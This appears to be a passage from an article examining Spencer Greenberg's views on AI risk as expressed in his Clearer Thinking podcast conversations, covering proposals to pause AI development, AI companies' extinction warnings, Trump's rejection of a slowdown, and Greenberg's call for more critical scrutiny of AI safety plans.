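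He partly accepted the argument about careful developers. He said people at OpenAI and DeepMind clearly had significant concerns about safety, but the most worried people would reply that anyone as worried as they are wouldn't be building AI at all. He also suggested that Hoffman might be willing to take more risk than others. Hoffman replied that somebody would always accept the risk, so it was better to back careful developers. That conclusion follows only if governments can't stop careless developers, and Bourgon's agreement is meant to stop them.

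Hoffman also argued that companies learn to make AI safe by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong. Ten months later, talking with Meindertsma on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg wondered whether this approach was safe. It might work if AI's abilities improve smoothly, but not if they jump suddenly, as he had feared when he talked to McKee. A careful company might also push its competitors to be less careful.

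He was just as critical of Meindertsma's proposal to pause the largest models until developers could prove that new ones were safe. Greenberg couldn't see how anyone could prove this of an AI that finds bugs in software, since the same skill helps programmers fix bugs and hackers exploit them. He said the test couldn't be whether people can misuse something, because you can kill someone with a flashlight. Meindertsma admitted that he didn't know how to define provable safety and wasn't sure anyone could achieve it, which means a pause with that condition might never end.

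### AI companies and Trump

Greenberg told Bourgon on Clearer Thinking that it would be "a very strange strategy" for AI companies to exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful, as some people accuse them of doing. He said a company that claims its technology might end the world is likely to attract regulators. He had told Meindertsma in 2024 that he suspected that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind took many of the risks seriously, but would rather build AI themselves than leave it to someone else.

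In September 2026, employees who had resigned from leading AI companies, and some who still worked there, warned publicly of human extinction. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes the resulting pressure on politicians and chief executives to respond. Such warnings do seem to attract regulation, as Greenberg expected. But Bourgon pointed out that the companies' lobbyists work hard to avoid it, and a company can warn about a distant catastrophe while opposing a particular bill. Greenberg's argument makes it unlikely that companies issue these warnings purely as marketing, though their motives may be mixed.

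Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called for a coordinated slowdown that month. Amodei said companies might need an exemption from competition law. In May, Greenberg had asked Bourgon whether it was really illegal for companies to agree to slow down a technology, and Bourgon said it was, as far as he understood.

Greenberg also told Bourgon that President Trump seemed opposed to AI regulation, but he thought Trump would step in if he believed that AI threatened the whole world and that he could protect it. Greenberg added that the prospect of praise would help. Bourgon agreed, and guessed that Trump hadn't spent much time on the arguments.

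In September, Trump rejected calls to slow AI, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), but insisted that he wasn't downplaying the risk (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). On 21 September he dismissed the idea that robots would attack people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

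Greenberg could still be right, since he was talking about what Trump would do if he were convinced. But Trump may be hard to convince, since even warnings from the heads of the companies weren't enough. His remark about winning also suggests that he, like Greenberg, saw AI as a source of power for whoever gets there first, though Greenberg considers that a reason to worry.

### His own priorities

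In his conversations with Aguirre, Woods, Hoffman and Meindertsma, Greenberg did not rank policy priorities or say that he supports a pause. Aguirre, not Greenberg, proposed limits on computing power and stricter legal liability for AI companies. When Meindertsma asked on Clearer Thinking about alternatives to a pause, Greenberg listed government policy, influencing the big AI companies and technical safety research. He said these could complement a pause but did not say which he would put first.

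In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. That June, Greenberg told Hoffman that, as he understood it, people calling for a pause wanted companies to stop releasing new systems, but not to stop doing research. If he meant this letter, he probably hadn't studied it closely. He didn't tell Hoffman or Meindertsma whether he had signed it. Whether he has signed such letters or given money to AI projects would be better evidence of his priorities than the questions he asks guests.

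He was more definite about research. At the end of the Hoffman episode of Clearer Thinking, a listener asked for his ideas on human-level AI, and he said there was "not nearly enough red teaming" of plans to make AI safe. He thought leading researchers should explain to one another why they expect each other's approaches to fail, so that they can improve their plans. He thought many were working on their own strategies without addressing the objections of colleagues who doubted those strategies.

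In the same answer, Greenberg said that the threat from human-level AI was "certainly not my focus" and that many people had smarter things to say about it. He probably recorded this before March 2023, since he spoke of GPT-4 as still in development. He has since devoted many episodes to AI, in which he does some red teaming himself by collecting objections and putting them to people who have a plan.
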